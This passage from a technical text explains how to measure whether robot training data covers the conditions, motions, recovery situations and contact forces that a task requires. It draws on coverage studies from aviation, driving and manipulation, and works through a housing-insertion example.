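Stefani and colleagues ran a full trial of the German Aerospace Center's method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They divided the difference in altitude into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time to the closest approach into 60. The system's most recent advice could take nine values. The combinations make 55,296,000 cells.

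The group then reduced the previous advice to a single range because it describes the system's own history, not the positions of the aircraft. They did the same for the other aircraft's vertical speed because it never changed in the simulations. This left 192,000 cells.

Physics removed more. A collision is impossible if the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to meet in the time left. With a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute and a near miss defined as 100 feet, the largest relevant gap in feet is:

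smaller of 1,500 and (100 + 3,200 × minutes left)

Ten seconds before the closest approach, the limit is about 633 feet. The group also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart, which left 76,416 cells.

The data came from earlier simulations and had 1.97 million rows, which fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. After the removals, coverage was 2,001 of 76,416 cells, or 2.62%. The percentage fell because the group had removed more than two thirds of the filled cells, but narrowing the domain also cut the number of cells still to fill by about 60%. The calculation produced a list of the 74,415 missing cells for new simulations.

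One of the reductions is more questionable than the others. The group merged the 32 ranges of the intruder's vertical speed because its own simulations had not varied it, but other aircraft do climb and descend. If the ranges had stayed in the count, the same rows would have covered about 0.1% of the cells. A robot team could do the same by dropping surface as a parameter because every recording shows a dry part, and readers couldn't tell from the resulting percentage.

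Stefani and colleagues checked scenarios they had run with the finished system, not the data used to train its neural networks, so their result is a test check, as defined earlier. The counting works equally well on an archive, but a full score would then mean only that each cell has a demonstration. Even for tests, the group calls coverage necessary but not sufficient, since a system can be tested in a condition without behaving correctly there.

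The same simulations also show that coverage can look much higher when each parameter is measured alone. In a companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measured each parameter of the vertical system separately. The data covered 64% of the range for the aircraft's own vertical speed, 90% for altitude difference and 100% for time. The two papers use different ranges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference between 64% and 3% is too large for that to explain much of it.

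### How many episodes fill a cell?

Requiring only one episode to count a cell as covered is a very low standard. The workstation's covered cells average fewer than five episodes each, and with a minimum of ten, 600 episodes could cover at most 60 of the 256 cells. The team has to choose this minimum and decide how much a cell with too few episodes counts toward coverage.

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, give partial credit. Their work at the Dutch research organisation TNO concerns automated driving, where engineers sort recorded traffic into categories such as "cut-in" and attach tags such as "truck". Their tag-based score is:

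coverage(n) = sum of min(n, count) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The sum runs over every combination of a tag and a category. The cap at n keeps common situations from making up for rare ones. De Gelder and colleagues calculated the score for more than 200,000 motorway scenarios, with 18 tags and ten categories. Every combination had at least ten examples, so the score was 100% for n = 10. It was lower for n = 100 because some combinations had fewer than 100 examples. For instance, only 12 scenarios included both a lane change by the recorded car with a vehicle behind it and another vehicle moving to the right.

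The group calls this Type I coverage, which measures whether the collected scenarios cover the declared domain. Type II coverage measures whether the chosen categories account for everything in the recordings. In the motorway data, about 75% of all moments belonged to at least one scenario. Adding one category, "no leading vehicle", would have raised this to 100%, which shows that a vague category can produce a perfect score. Robot archives also need the Type II check. If an operator drops a housing and picks it up again, the recording contains a recovery that none of the five declared parameters describes, but a policy may still learn from it.

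Some conditions are also harder to learn than others. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, adapted the capped count to the training data of a route planner and multiplied it by a factor for difficulty:

competence = min(n, count) / n × (1 − complexity)

The coverage formula is meant to require more examples of complex scenes, but it does not quite do that. Once a scene has n examples, further ones add nothing, so a scene with a complexity of 0.4 can never score above 0.6. The count also includes snapshots taken half a second apart, so following one car for ten seconds can add 20 examples. Setting a separate minimum number of examples for each cell would express the intended requirement more directly.

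Yang and colleagues use such minimums, together with a weight for each cell:

risk-weighted coverage = sum of the weights of cells that reach their minimum / sum of all weights

A cell just below its minimum adds nothing to the coverage score. Each cell's weight reflects how often the robot will meet that condition and how bad a failure there would be, and the team must set the weights before it sees any results. The data also passes a separate gate only if every critical cell reaches its own minimum.

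The workstation example shows why the gate has to be separate from the coverage score. If each critical cell has a weight of 10, every other cell has a weight of 1, and the minimum stays at one episode, the archive scores (6 × 10 + 122) / (32 × 10 + 224), or 33%. With equal weights it would score 50%. If operators then filled all the ordinary cells but no more critical ones, the equally weighted score would rise to 90%, but the archive would still fail the gate because 26 critical cells would be empty.

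The weak part of the proposal is how it justifies the minimums. Yang and colleagues want the team to use a confidence interval or a bound on rare failures, such as the rule of three, by which 300 independent runs without a failure suggest a failure rate of at most about 1%. Applied to the 32 critical cells, this would require 9,600 demonstrations, 16 times the whole archive. But the rule applies to runs of the system whose failure rate is being estimated, and demonstrations contain no outcomes of the trained policy, which did not exist when operators made them. Three hundred successful demonstrations are evidence of how reliably people insert oily housings, and only if the team did not delete the failed attempts.

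A policy could learn a simple insertion from 30 examples or still fail after 300, and the bound doesn't indicate which to expect. The bound does suit the separate gate that Yang and colleagues set for the trained model's measured results. A team could set a better-founded minimum for the archive by training the policy on, say, 10, 30 and 100 episodes per cell and testing where its success levels off. Until a team has done that for comparable cells, the minimum is a judgement, and the team should record it as one and still fix it in advance.

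### Measures that do without cells

Cells have hard edges, so presses of 24.9 N and 25.1 N fall into different ranges although the difference would hardly affect the policy, while presses of 26 N and 40 N fall into the same one. Geometric measures avoid this by treating each recording as a point in a space with one axis per parameter. Stefani and colleagues summarise Hirschle and colleagues' 2024 comparison of such measures.

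A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points, like a rubber band stretched around pins. Coverage is the share of the domain inside it. The hull includes any gaps between the points, and it becomes hard to calculate with many parameters. If only position and force are considered at the workstation, the archive has no recordings in the corner that is both beyond 10 mm and above 25 N, so its recordings can occupy at most 79% of the area. A hull around them would include part of that empty corner and give a coverage of up to 89%. A hole in the middle of the data would not lower this figure.

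Another method is to draw a sphere around each data point and measure the total volume the spheres enclose. The result depends heavily on the radius. With recordings at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 mm, a radius of 1 mm covers 10 mm out of 20, or 50%. With a radius of 3 mm, the intervals merge and extend past both ends of the domain, giving 130% coverage. Excluding the space outside the domain would keep coverage from exceeding 100%, but the result would still depend on the radius. The team would also have to decide how many newtons count as the same distance as one millimetre.

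Hirschle and colleagues favoured kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each point and adds the bumps, so the result is high where recordings are dense and low where they are sparse. The method works better with many parameters and can locate the sparse regions. The user must still choose the width of the bumps and the density below which a region counts as a gap.

None of these measures naturally handles housing type or surface, because there is no numerical distance between "oily" and "dry". The team would need a separate calculation for each of the six combinations of housing type and surface. Density estimates are most useful inside a cell, for checking whether the recordings at 25–40 N are all near 26 N. Cells are still the better format for a gate because another engineer can recount them.

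### Every cell, or the likely ones?

These formulas reflect a disagreement about what coverage is for. Stefani and colleagues require every possible cell to be covered, even the improbable ones. They concede that treating cells equally can direct effort to conditions that rarely arise, and they mention the opposite tradition in software testing, in which Cotroneo and colleagues choose tests according to expected use.

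*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates the share of expected use that falls in conditions with too few examples. It builds on the Good-Turing method, which estimates how much of a population is still unseen from the number of kinds seen only rarely. One illustration uses recordings of human movement and requires at least 150 examples of each activity. Walking has 307, so it adds nothing to the blind spot. Forward falls have 122, so their full 7.3% share counts. Climbing stairs has 134 and an 8% share, but a risk weight of 0.6 reduces its contribution to 4.8%.

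The shares in that illustration match the proportions of the recordings, nearly 15% of which are forward or backward falls. People do not fall that often. Somebody chose to record so many falls, just as a robot team chooses to record oily parts, so these proportions cannot be used as estimates of expected use. A robot team would have to take the shares from its declaration or from a job log.

Even with the right shares, weighting by use can hide gaps in rare but critical conditions. If 5% of the housings are oily, 10% of the insertions need more than 25 N, and the two are unrelated, the critical cells account for 0.5% of the work. An archive could omit all 32 critical cells and still score 99.5%. On a line that makes 2,000 insertions a day, the policy would then encounter an unrecorded critical condition about ten times a day.

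Matching expected proportions is a further requirement, and it can conflict with filling cells. In their companion paper, Stefani and colleagues measure the mismatch for each parameter with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = sum over all ranges of P × ln(P / Q)

The divergence D compares each range's share of the data, Q, with its expected share, P, and is zero when the two match in every range. Under the suggested limits, which are guidance without regulatory force, a D below 0.15 is good and a D of 0.5 or more is a failure. In the aircraft data, 90% of the ranges for altitude difference were filled, but D was 1.04 because most rows had a difference close to zero. Cramér's V is reported alongside D and is calculated here as the square root of the sum of (Q − P)² / P. The same altitude data was rated good on this measure.

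The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. If a quarter of the workstation's 600 episodes show oily parts, against an expected 5%, the divergence is 0.14, which counts as good. But Cramér's V is 0.92, far above its failure threshold of 0.40, because it rises steeply when a rare range has more episodes than expected. Teams usually want that surplus in training data.

If operators fill the 26 empty critical cells with ten episodes each, nearly half of the archive will be oily episodes, and the divergence will rise to 0.45, which is poor on the scale. The companion paper's procedure checks proportions first, then combinations, and repeats both checks if either falls short. At this workstation, correcting the data to pass one check would keep making it fail the other.

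The two requirements do not conflict if they apply to different sets of data. The training archive has to fill the critical cells, even if this skews its proportions, and operators can choose which ordinary cells to record next based on expected use. A separate set of test conditions can then match the proportions of the job log.

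## Which positions and motions has the archive recorded?

The coverage counts so far describe the conditions around each episode, such as the housing type or the light. A policy also needs examples of the arm's positions and movements, which the declaration only partly determines. The declaration can limit a housing to within 20 mm of its nominal position, but the gripper's position after a poor grasp depends on the policy.

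### From logged signals to motion cells

Most robot archives store the joint angles at each time step, and the team can use them to calculate the tool's pose and speed. Forward kinematics combines the joint angles with the dimensions of the arm to give the tool pose, which is the position and orientation of the gripper. If the tool moves 4 mm between two frames recorded 1/30 of a second apart, its average speed is 120 mm/s. The team needs the log with the highest sampling rate to measure peak speeds, because a brief burst of speed can begin and end between two frames.

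The team should use measured positions, since the arm doesn't follow its commands exactly. *Leveraging VR Robot Games to Facilitate Data Collection for Embodied Intelligence Tasks* (Zhang, Huang and Ye, 2026) describes a virtual-reality system in which people steer a simulated humanoid. To suppress jitter, a filter closes only a tenth of the remaining gap to a new joint command at each step. After a sudden command to turn by 10°, the joint's target moves 1° in the first step and a total of about 6.5° after ten, so speeds calculated from the raw commands would be too high.

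Task phases need labels because a gripper 10 mm above the fixture may be bringing a part or leaving without one, and the correct next movement is different in each case. For the housings, the phases might be approach, grasp, carry, align, press and retreat. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, operators marked the boundaries between steps while recording, using a foot pedal or buttons on the control handles.

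To find the motions the domain requires, the team can use inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that put the tool in a given pose. Running it over every declared part position, and adding the tilts and speeds each phase needs, produces a list of required motion cells. A seven-joint arm can usually reach the same tool pose with its elbow in many different places, so tool poses and joint positions need separate counts.

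Each episode belongs to exactly one of the workstation's condition cells but passes through many motion cells. The team should therefore count the distinct episodes that enter each motion cell rather than the frames, because frames accumulate in one cell whenever the arm waits. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the humanoid's base was moving in only 46% of frames.

A list made this way covers only insertions that go to plan. A policy that closes the gripper slightly late may tilt the housing by 6°, and it must then act from a state that the declared conditions don't describe. Another policy trained on the same archive might drift to the left instead. The declaration can limit joint angles and speeds, and a controller can enforce those limits, but nobody knows which states within them a policy will visit until it runs. During the data check, the team can compare the archive with the planned motions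 and with a list of mishaps it has chosen to prepare for.

### Two published scores

Zhang and colleagues recorded 17 successful episodes in which the humanoid picked up rubbish and put it in a bin. They divided the range of each dimension into 20 intervals, calculated the share of intervals that contained at least one of the 26,882 frames, and averaged these shares within groups of dimensions. Coverage was 95% for the body joints, 98% for the arm positions and 88% for the robot's position in the room, the lowest of the groups they call major.

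Wrist rotation reached only 25%, and Zhang and colleagues left it out of their overall average of 95%. Including it would lower the average to between 82% and 84%, depending on the weighting. They expected the low figure because the task mostly requires the arm to move without turning the wrist. Their explanation is reasonable for rubbish standing upright, but if a declared domain also included objects lying on their sides, wrist rotation could be the most important gap in the archive.

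Averages of single dimensions also leave out combinations. The two arms' target positions have six dimensions, which combine into 20⁶, or 64 million, cells. The 26,882 frames could fill at most 0.04% of them.

In *Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points for Navigation in Dynamic Environments*, Ghani, Lee and Xiao (2025) counted combinations of conditions in training data for a robot that drives among moving obstacles. They took recorded drives and used a computer to generate obstacle paths that would make each drive a sensible route. They then divided four factors into bins: an obstacle's distance from the robot, its direction from the robot, its speed and its heading. Coverage was 100% for each factor alone and for every pair, 93.20% to 100% for sets of three, and 62.21% for all four together. There are roughly a million combinations of bins across the four factors, so several hundred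 thousand were empty. An older generator had covered at least 89% of each factor alone but only 11.05% of the four-factor combinations.

Both scores depend on where the bins begin and end. Ghani and colleagues' speed bins run from 1 to 2 metres per second. They drew the speeds of the obstacles they counted from the same range, so full coverage of speed was almost guaranteed. Half of their 60 test environments had obstacles moving at 0.5 to 1 metres per second, outside the bins.

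Zhang and colleagues say only that their bins divide each dimension's value range. If that is the range seen in the recordings, a joint that only ever moved between 10° and 30° would get 20 bins of 1° each and could score 100%, even if the job required it to turn through 180°. The bins should span the range the domain requires, including values that were never recorded.

No archive could fill a grid over every joint of a robot, so it is more practical to use a few small groups of dimensions whose combination affects the task. At the housing workstation, one group might be the phase, the tilt of the tool and the downward speed. The same counting would work for these groups, although Ghani and colleagues' four factors describe obstacles rather than the robot's own joints.

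### Why skilled demonstrations leave recovery states empty

Skilled operators rarely drop a housing, so their recordings contain few examples of what to do after a drop. Collection rules remove some of those examples. Zhang and colleagues' system saves only successful episodes and discards the recording if a user gives up partway.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much harm such gaps can do. Suppose that a cloned policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε, averaged over the states in the demonstrations, and that an episode has T decisions. If each decision costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), the policy's expected total cost can exceed the demonstrator's by at most:

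T² × ε

An average ABC-130K episode lasts a minute and a half, so a policy that plans one second at a time and carries out each plan in full would make roughly 100 decisions per episode. With an ε of 0.1%, the expected number of mistakes along the demonstrated path is 0.1 per episode. Each mistake could spoil up to 100 decisions, because no recording shows how to return to that path, so the upper bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 spoiled decisions per episode. If the policy always recovered at once, the number would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. For a task twice as long, the upper bound rises to 40.

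This is a worst case, and later work has revised it in both directions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that longer tasks need not require more demonstrations. The result applies when developers train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the action the demonstrator took. It also requires a limit on the total reward for an episode, as when a task either succeeds or fails, and a model that can represent the demonstrator's behaviour without becoming more complex as the task gets longer.

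Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a policy's small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine itself is stable. Their proof covers smooth policies that always choose the same action in the same state. A policy always makes small errors because joint commands are continuous numbers, and it almost never reproduces one exactly. If an error grew by 5% at each of 100 steps, an initial 0.1 mm would become 13 mm.

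A policy can avoid that exponential growth by predicting several actions at once, according to 2025 work by Thomas Zhang, Simchowitz and others cited in *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*. Adding noise to the expert's actions during recording also works. Many robot policies already predict actions in batches, including those trained on ABC-130K. These methods keep small errors from growing, but they don't teach a policy how to pick up a part it has dropped.

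These analyses support listing recoveries separately, because an archive can contain every planned motion and still have nothing the policy could use to learn how to correct a mistake. They don't give a number of recovery recordings that a team could write into its declaration.

### Recording recoveries on purpose

*Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* describes β-Data, a dataset of deliberately collected recoveries. One person operates the robot and keeps trying to finish the task. A second person, the adversary, makes reversible changes, such as taking a packed item out of its box or joining two Lego bricks that the operator has just pulled apart. The operator carries on without a reset. In simulation, a program plays the adversary.

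A policy cloned from recordings of genuine mistakes may learn the mistakes along with the corrections. This method avoids that problem because the adversary can create the bad state, as in β-Data, so the operator doesn't have to demonstrate how to get into it. But the adversary's hands may be within reach of a moving arm, so these sessions need their own safety rules even if the declared domain excludes people.

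The researchers measure the result as connected behavioural coverage. They divide each episode into segments in which the robot handles one object, and label where that object starts and ends. If the two locations differ, the segment produces a directed edge, a one-way link such as "cracker box, from large tray to medium tray". The score is the number of different edges within a given number of recorded hours.

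In simulated packing, the standard demonstrations and β-Data both show the cracker box in the same four places, on the table and in three trays. A check of locations alone would not distinguish them, but the standard demonstrations contain three directed edges between those places and β-Data contains seven. Four places allow 12 directed edges, so the counts would be 25% and 58% of the possible total. The researchers report the counts without a total. To calculate a coverage percentage, a team would have to decide which edges its domain requires, for example whether it needs the one from "housing on the bench" back to "housing in the gripper".

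The pattern was similar in real packing. Across the 82 combinations of object and location that appear in both datasets, β-Data had 121 edges and the standard demonstrations had 72. β-Data had half as many episodes (156 against 312) but a similar number of hours, because its episodes were longer. A rule that counted only whole episodes would have ranked the standard demonstrations higher, even though they had fewer edges.

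To see whether the difference affected behaviour, the researchers trained the same pretrained model on each kind of data and gave each resulting policy 20 trials per task on physical robots, using arrangements outside the training data:

| Task | Edges, standard | Edges, β-Data | Successes, standard | Successes, β-Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing groceries | 72 | 125 | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Sorting one Lego assembly | 15 | 19 | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
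| Sorting two Lego assemblies | 15 | 19 | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Folding pants | Not counted | Not counted | 3 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Folding a T-shirt | Not counted | Not counted | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Across the five tasks, policies trained on standard demonstrations succeeded in 19 out of 100 runs, and those trained on β-Data succeeded in 60. Both sets of policies predicted 60 actions at a time, so predicting actions in batches by itself did not make up for the recoveries missing from the standard demonstrations. In one simulated run, a policy trained on standard demonstrations closed its gripper 23 times near a tuna can and never lifted it. From the same starting position, the β-Data policy lifted the can with its left gripper, handed it to the right one and packed it.

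The robot results are a good reason to record recoveries, but the edge count is a crude measure of them. It ignores the object's pose and everything else in the scene, so an easy transfer and a difficult regrasp can count as the same edge. Larger gains in edges also didn't always bring larger gains in success. The Lego data had only four more edges, yet successes on the single assembly rose by 14, while packing had 53 more edges and eight more successes. The forces during a recovery need to be counted separately.

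The benefit of recovery recordings also depends on the rest of the training. With only 0.65 hours of data in simulation, standard demonstrations led to 16.5% success and recovery recordings to 6.0%, so a team with a very small archive should probably record ordinary insertions first. The β-Data policies also received their own last 120 actions. Without that history, their success on long, unfamiliar tasks in simulation fell from 57.6% to 41.6%, perhaps because a single image often does not show whether the robot has just failed a grasp or is about to try one.

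### Finding the weak phases

An adversary can create far more mishaps than operators have time to record, so the team has to choose which ones to record. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes software that tracks robot data from recording to the release of a policy. Before training, it produces a dataset health report that shows how well the archive covers each phase of the task, where failures occur and what evidence is missing. The report draws on rejected episodes as well as accepted ones, which is useful for recoveries because an episode that is unfit for training can still show where operators get into trouble. The software also freezes the selection of episodes before training, so another engineer can later identify exactly which episodes the policy learned from.

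The software labels failures automatically. In a benchmark of 500 episodes from 25 tasks, it identified the phase in which an attempt failed with 88.0% accuracy, while human annotators agreed with each other 91.0% of the time. A vision-language model given the video directly reached only 58.0%. The software's labels are accurate enough to show when a phase has hardly any recordings, but a person should check them in cells where the count is close to the minimum.

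*RoboLineage* also tested whether such reports lead to better recordings. Operators followed the software's recommendations to add 30 demonstrations in each of three rounds. Success at stacking cubes rose from 25.0% to 83.3%, compared with 36.7% when the same number of new demonstrations followed a random plan. For opening a drawer, final success was 78.9% with the recommendations and 37.8% with the random plan. Success on both tasks was slightly higher when human experts chose what to record.

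Those recommendations relied on 30 physical-robot trials of the current policy in each round. Before a first release, the team has only the report on the recordings, so it has to guess which mishaps its policy will cause. Corrections recorded during a policy's own trials are more precise, but *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* warns that they are tied to that policy's mistakes and may be less useful for the next version.

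### Recordings from other robots, simulation and generators

An archive may also contain recordings from other robots. Zhang and colleagues cite Open X-Embodiment, a collection from many kinds of robots, as evidence that pooling such data is valuable. That supports training on the pooled data, but whether a recording fills a cell for a particular arm depends on what the cell describes.

The β-Data experiments used two makes of arm, one with seven joints and one with six. Both could hold a jar in the same pose, but their joint angles would differ. A recording from the seven-joint arm could therefore count as coverage of a tool pose for the six-joint arm, if that arm can reach it, but not as coverage of a joint position. The researchers collected separate data for each robot, so their results do not show how well recoveries transfer between them.

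A simulation of the same arm can supply joint positions directly. It is weaker evidence for recoveries because they depend on how a part slips, falls or comes to rest, which a simulator may get wrong.

Generated demonstrations can cover one kind of variation well while adding little of another. In *OneDemo*, Qian, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a program to edit a single successful demonstration to work with objects in new positions. They generated 1,000 simulated demonstrations for each of nine two-armed tasks and compared them with an existing dataset, DexMimicGen. The spread of object positions was almost identical, with an average ratio of 1.003. They calculated the spread from the span containing 95% of the values in each dimension, so a gap in the middle or a missing combination of values would not necessarily lower the ratio.

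The robots' motions relative to the objects varied less than in DexMimicGen. Policies trained on the generated data still succeeded in 99.6% of tests, against 76.3% for the same type of policy trained on DexMimicGen, and Qian and colleagues suggest that the consistency helped. But their program does not react to anything that happens within a segment, and they kept only the successful results. Unless the original demonstration contained a recovery, the 1,000 copies are unlikely to include one, however well they cover the object positions.

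Each source should therefore have its own column in the coverage table. A team could use these rules:

| Source | Can count towards | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| This robot, with the same gripper and sensors | All motion cells | Labels and units |
| Another robot | Tool poses and phases | Whether this arm can follow the same path at the same speed |
| Simulation of this robot | Tool poses, joint positions and phases | Whether a sample of the motions works on the real arm |
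| Generated from recordings | The same cells as its source allows | How many original recordings the copies came from |

Suppose the table cell for a housing tilted by more than 5° in the gripper has four episodes from this robot, 40 from simulation and 200 that a program generated from two of those four real episodes. The table should list the three counts separately and note that the 200 come from two originals. A combined total of 244 would pass a minimum of ten, although people have demonstrated this recovery on the real arm only four times.

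For critical cells, only recordings from this robot should count towards the minimum. For other cells, the team could accept borrowed recordings if it had already trained policies for a similar task with and without them, and found that they helped on this robot. The team should set this rule before it calculates coverage, because a generator can produce recordings for almost any empty cell overnight.

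## Which forces and kinds of contact has the archive recorded?

Two housings can follow the same path into the fixture at the same speed, even though one slides in at 8 N and the other needs 35 N. Both insertions fall in the same motion cells. The team can tell them apart only if the archive includes a force signal, and that depends on the sensors the robot carried during recording.

### What each sensor measures

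Cameras are a weak substitute for a force sensor. Tsuji, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics*, note that nobody can measure interaction forces directly from images, and that the hand often hides the point of contact. Robots that measure force use one or more of these methods:

| Sensor | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
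| Force-torque sensor at the wrist | The wrench, meaning three forces and three torques, from everything beyond the wrist | How hard the fingers squeeze, and any contact further up the arm |
| Torque sensors in the joints | Loads from contact along most of the arm | Small forces at the tool, which are hard to separate from friction and the arm's own weight |
| Motor currents | An estimate of joint torque, without an extra sensor | The same small forces, with more error because friction in the gears also changes the current |
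| Tactile skin | Where the fingers touch and how the pressure spreads | Contact outside the skin, and often the force in newtons |

The wrist sensor does not measure grip force because two fingers push on a housing with equal and opposite forces, which cancel before they reach the wrist. If the declaration limits grip force, a wrist sensor alone cannot show whether the recordings stay within the limit.

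Force estimates from motor currents can be too noisy to help. In *ForceLDM*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) added such estimates to an existing policy's inputs. Its success rate rose from 15% to 25% at inserting a USB plug but fell from 25% to 10% at inserting a charger. With 20 trials per task, those are changes of two and three trials, so the estimates made no clear difference.

Tactile skins provide detailed readings that are hard to compare with a declared force limit. Kwon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Humanoid Visual-Tactile-Action Dataset for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, used robot hands with 1,062 sensors each. Operators handled a towel and a sponge with either strong or weak pressure, and a display helped them keep the pressure consistent. The sensor values run from 0 to 4,095 and are rescaled to between 0 and 1. Without a calibration to newtons, a team could confirm that the archive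 contains strong and weak grips, but could not tell whether a strong grip is within the declared limit.

### Which archives include force

Most of the large public archives were not designed around force. Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues (2026), in *ForceVLA2*, write that such archives rarely include it in a standard form, and cite BridgeData V2, AgiBot World and RoboMIND. The descriptions by Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues, Tsuji and colleagues and Davison, together with the ABC-130K download page, give this picture:

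| Archive | Size | Force or touch |
|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | More than 1 million trajectories from 22 kinds of robot | In only some of its component datasets |
| BridgeData V2 | More than 60,000 trajectories | None listed |
| DROID | 76,000 trajectories, 350 hours | None listed |
| ABC-130K | 134,806 episodes | None listed |
| RH20T | More than 110,000 sequences | Wrist force and torque, touch and sound |
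| REASSEMBLE | Assembly and disassembly tasks | Force |
| ForceVLA2-Dataset | 1,000 trajectories | Wrist force and torque, 300 readings a second |

Where the entry is "None listed", the files may still contain useful data. DROID's operators used the Franka Panda, and Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues give Franka arms as an example of torque-controlled robots, so DROID's raw files may include joint torques. The team should open one to check. For Open X-Embodiment, the team has to check each component dataset separately.

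RH20T is the large exception. Davison reports that it covers roughly 150 tasks, including wiping blackboards, plugging in USB cables and cutting vegetables. Archives of touch are often less useful for training a policy because they lack the actions that behaviour cloning needs. Kwon and colleagues compared seven earlier datasets that combine vision and touch, and only RH20T and one other included actions.

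### Preparing the force signals

A contact audit counts the kinds of contact in an archive and notes the forces in each. Before counting, the team has to line up the signals in time and remove forces that do not come from contact.

*ManipForce* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a handheld gripper with a force sensor at its wrist. The cameras take 30 images a second, and the sensor takes 200 readings a second. The group uses timestamps to match each image with all six or seven force readings taken between it and the neighbouring image. Keeping only one reading per image would lose short peaks in force.

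The sensor also carries the weight of the gripper, and its share of each reading changes as the gripper tilts. Lee and colleagues subtract it:

F_contact = F_measured − mg

τ_contact = τ_measured − r × mg

Here F is force, τ is torque, m is the mass of the tool, g is gravity expressed along the sensor's axes, r is the position of the tool's centre of mass, and × is the vector cross product. The group checked the correction by tilting the gripper up to 90° each way. Uncorrected forces reached 8 N in either direction, and corrected forces stayed within 1 N.

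An error of 8 N would make the workstation's count unreliable. Suppose the gripper has a mass of 0.8 kg and the team zeroed the sensor while it was horizontal. When the arm points the gripper down and presses with 20 N, the gripper's weight pulls the other way, so the sensor reads about 12 N and the press falls in the 5–15 N range instead of the 15–25 N range. Even after correction, an error of 1 N leaves doubt about any press between 24 and 26 N, and the team should flag these because 25 N is the limit for thin housings. Fast movement also adds error, since accelerating the same gripper at 5 m/s² takes 4 N, which can look like contact.

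Zeroing can also hide real forces. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) correct each robot recording by subtracting the touch reading in its first frame. This works if the hand starts empty. If a recording starts with a housing already in the fingers, the correction removes the grip force from the whole episode.

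The team then needs to look for saturation, which happens when the force exceeds what the sensor can measure. A sensor with a 40 N maximum records a 60 N press as 40 N, so the episode appears to be inside the declared range. The usual sign is several identical readings in a row at the sensor's maximum. Saturated episodes belong in a separate column for unknown force, not in the 25–40 N cells.

### How fast the sensor has to sample

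A sensor that takes 30 readings a second can miss a 20-millisecond jolt entirely, while one that takes 200 would take about four readings during it. When Lee and colleagues tested different sampling rates on gear assembly, success rose steadily from 40% at 30 readings a second to 95% at 200. They explain that slow sampling makes brief sticking and jamming hard to detect. In a related test, slow sampling did the most harm to lid opening, which depends on one brief spike in force, and less to box flipping, where forces change slowly.

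Tang and colleagues recorded force at only 30 readings a second, and their policy still assembled gears in 83% of 30 trials. The two results come from different gears, robots and models, so they do not contradict each other, but they show that no single minimum rate applies to all assembly work. The team should choose the rate from the shortest event the policy must detect. It should also check the rate in the stored files, since someone may have reduced it after recording.

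### Sorting the readings into contact regimes

A contact regime is a distinct way of touching, such as sliding or jamming, and the range of forces it involves. Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues divide their recordings by fixed thresholds. For example, they label a period as wiping if the tool moves more than 5 cm with a force above 10 N, and as pushing if it moves more than 5 cm vertically with a vertical force above 5 N. Frames that meet none of their rules count as exploring and make up 45.62% of the dataset, although all five of its tasks involve contact.

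Those thresholds suit their tasks but would fail at the workstation. In a jam, force rises while the tool stays still, so a jammed housing meets neither the wiping rule nor the pushing rule. It could end up under exploring, together with ordinary movement through the air. The workstation therefore needs its own rules, which use force, speed and how far the housing has gone in:

- Free motion: less than 2 N.
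- Impact: the force rises faster than 200 N per second just after first contact.
- Sliding: more than 2 N while the housing moves into the fixture.
- Sticking: more than 2 N with the housing still and fully in.
- Jamming: more than 2 N with the housing still for at least 0.1 seconds and not fully in.

The housing can also stay still for more than 0.1 seconds after a finished insertion, so identifying a jam requires the tool's position, which gives the depth, as well as the force signal.

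Suppose the team applies these rules to its 600 episodes. By peak force, 420 fall in the 5–15 N range, 150 in the 15–25 N range and 30 in the 25–40 N range. The audit by regime adds this:

| Regime | Episodes | Peak force | Typical duration | Main direction | Fastest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free motion | 600 | Under 2 N | 6 s | None | None |
| Impact | 210 | 3–12 N | 0.02 s | Down | 400 N/s |
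| Sliding | 600 | 5–38 N | 0.8 s | Down | 90 N/s |
| Sticking | 600 | 5–36 N | 0.3 s | Down | 20 N/s |
| Jamming | 0 | None | None | None | None |

The archive has episodes in all three force ranges, so coverage of single values is complete for force. But the operators lined up every housing well, and the archive has no jams. Whenever the force reached 20 N partway through a recorded insertion, the housing was still moving, and the right action was to keep pressing. In a jam, the arm should stop and back off at the same force. A policy cloned from these episodes has no example of that and may keep pressing.

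The direction column also shows a gap, because every recorded force is mainly downward, while a tilted housing would also push the gripper sideways and twist it. In the recordings by Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues, force direction depended on the task. Forces were mostly vertical when the robot pressed a bottle but spread over all three axes when it wiped a board, and assembling gears produced the widest range of torques.

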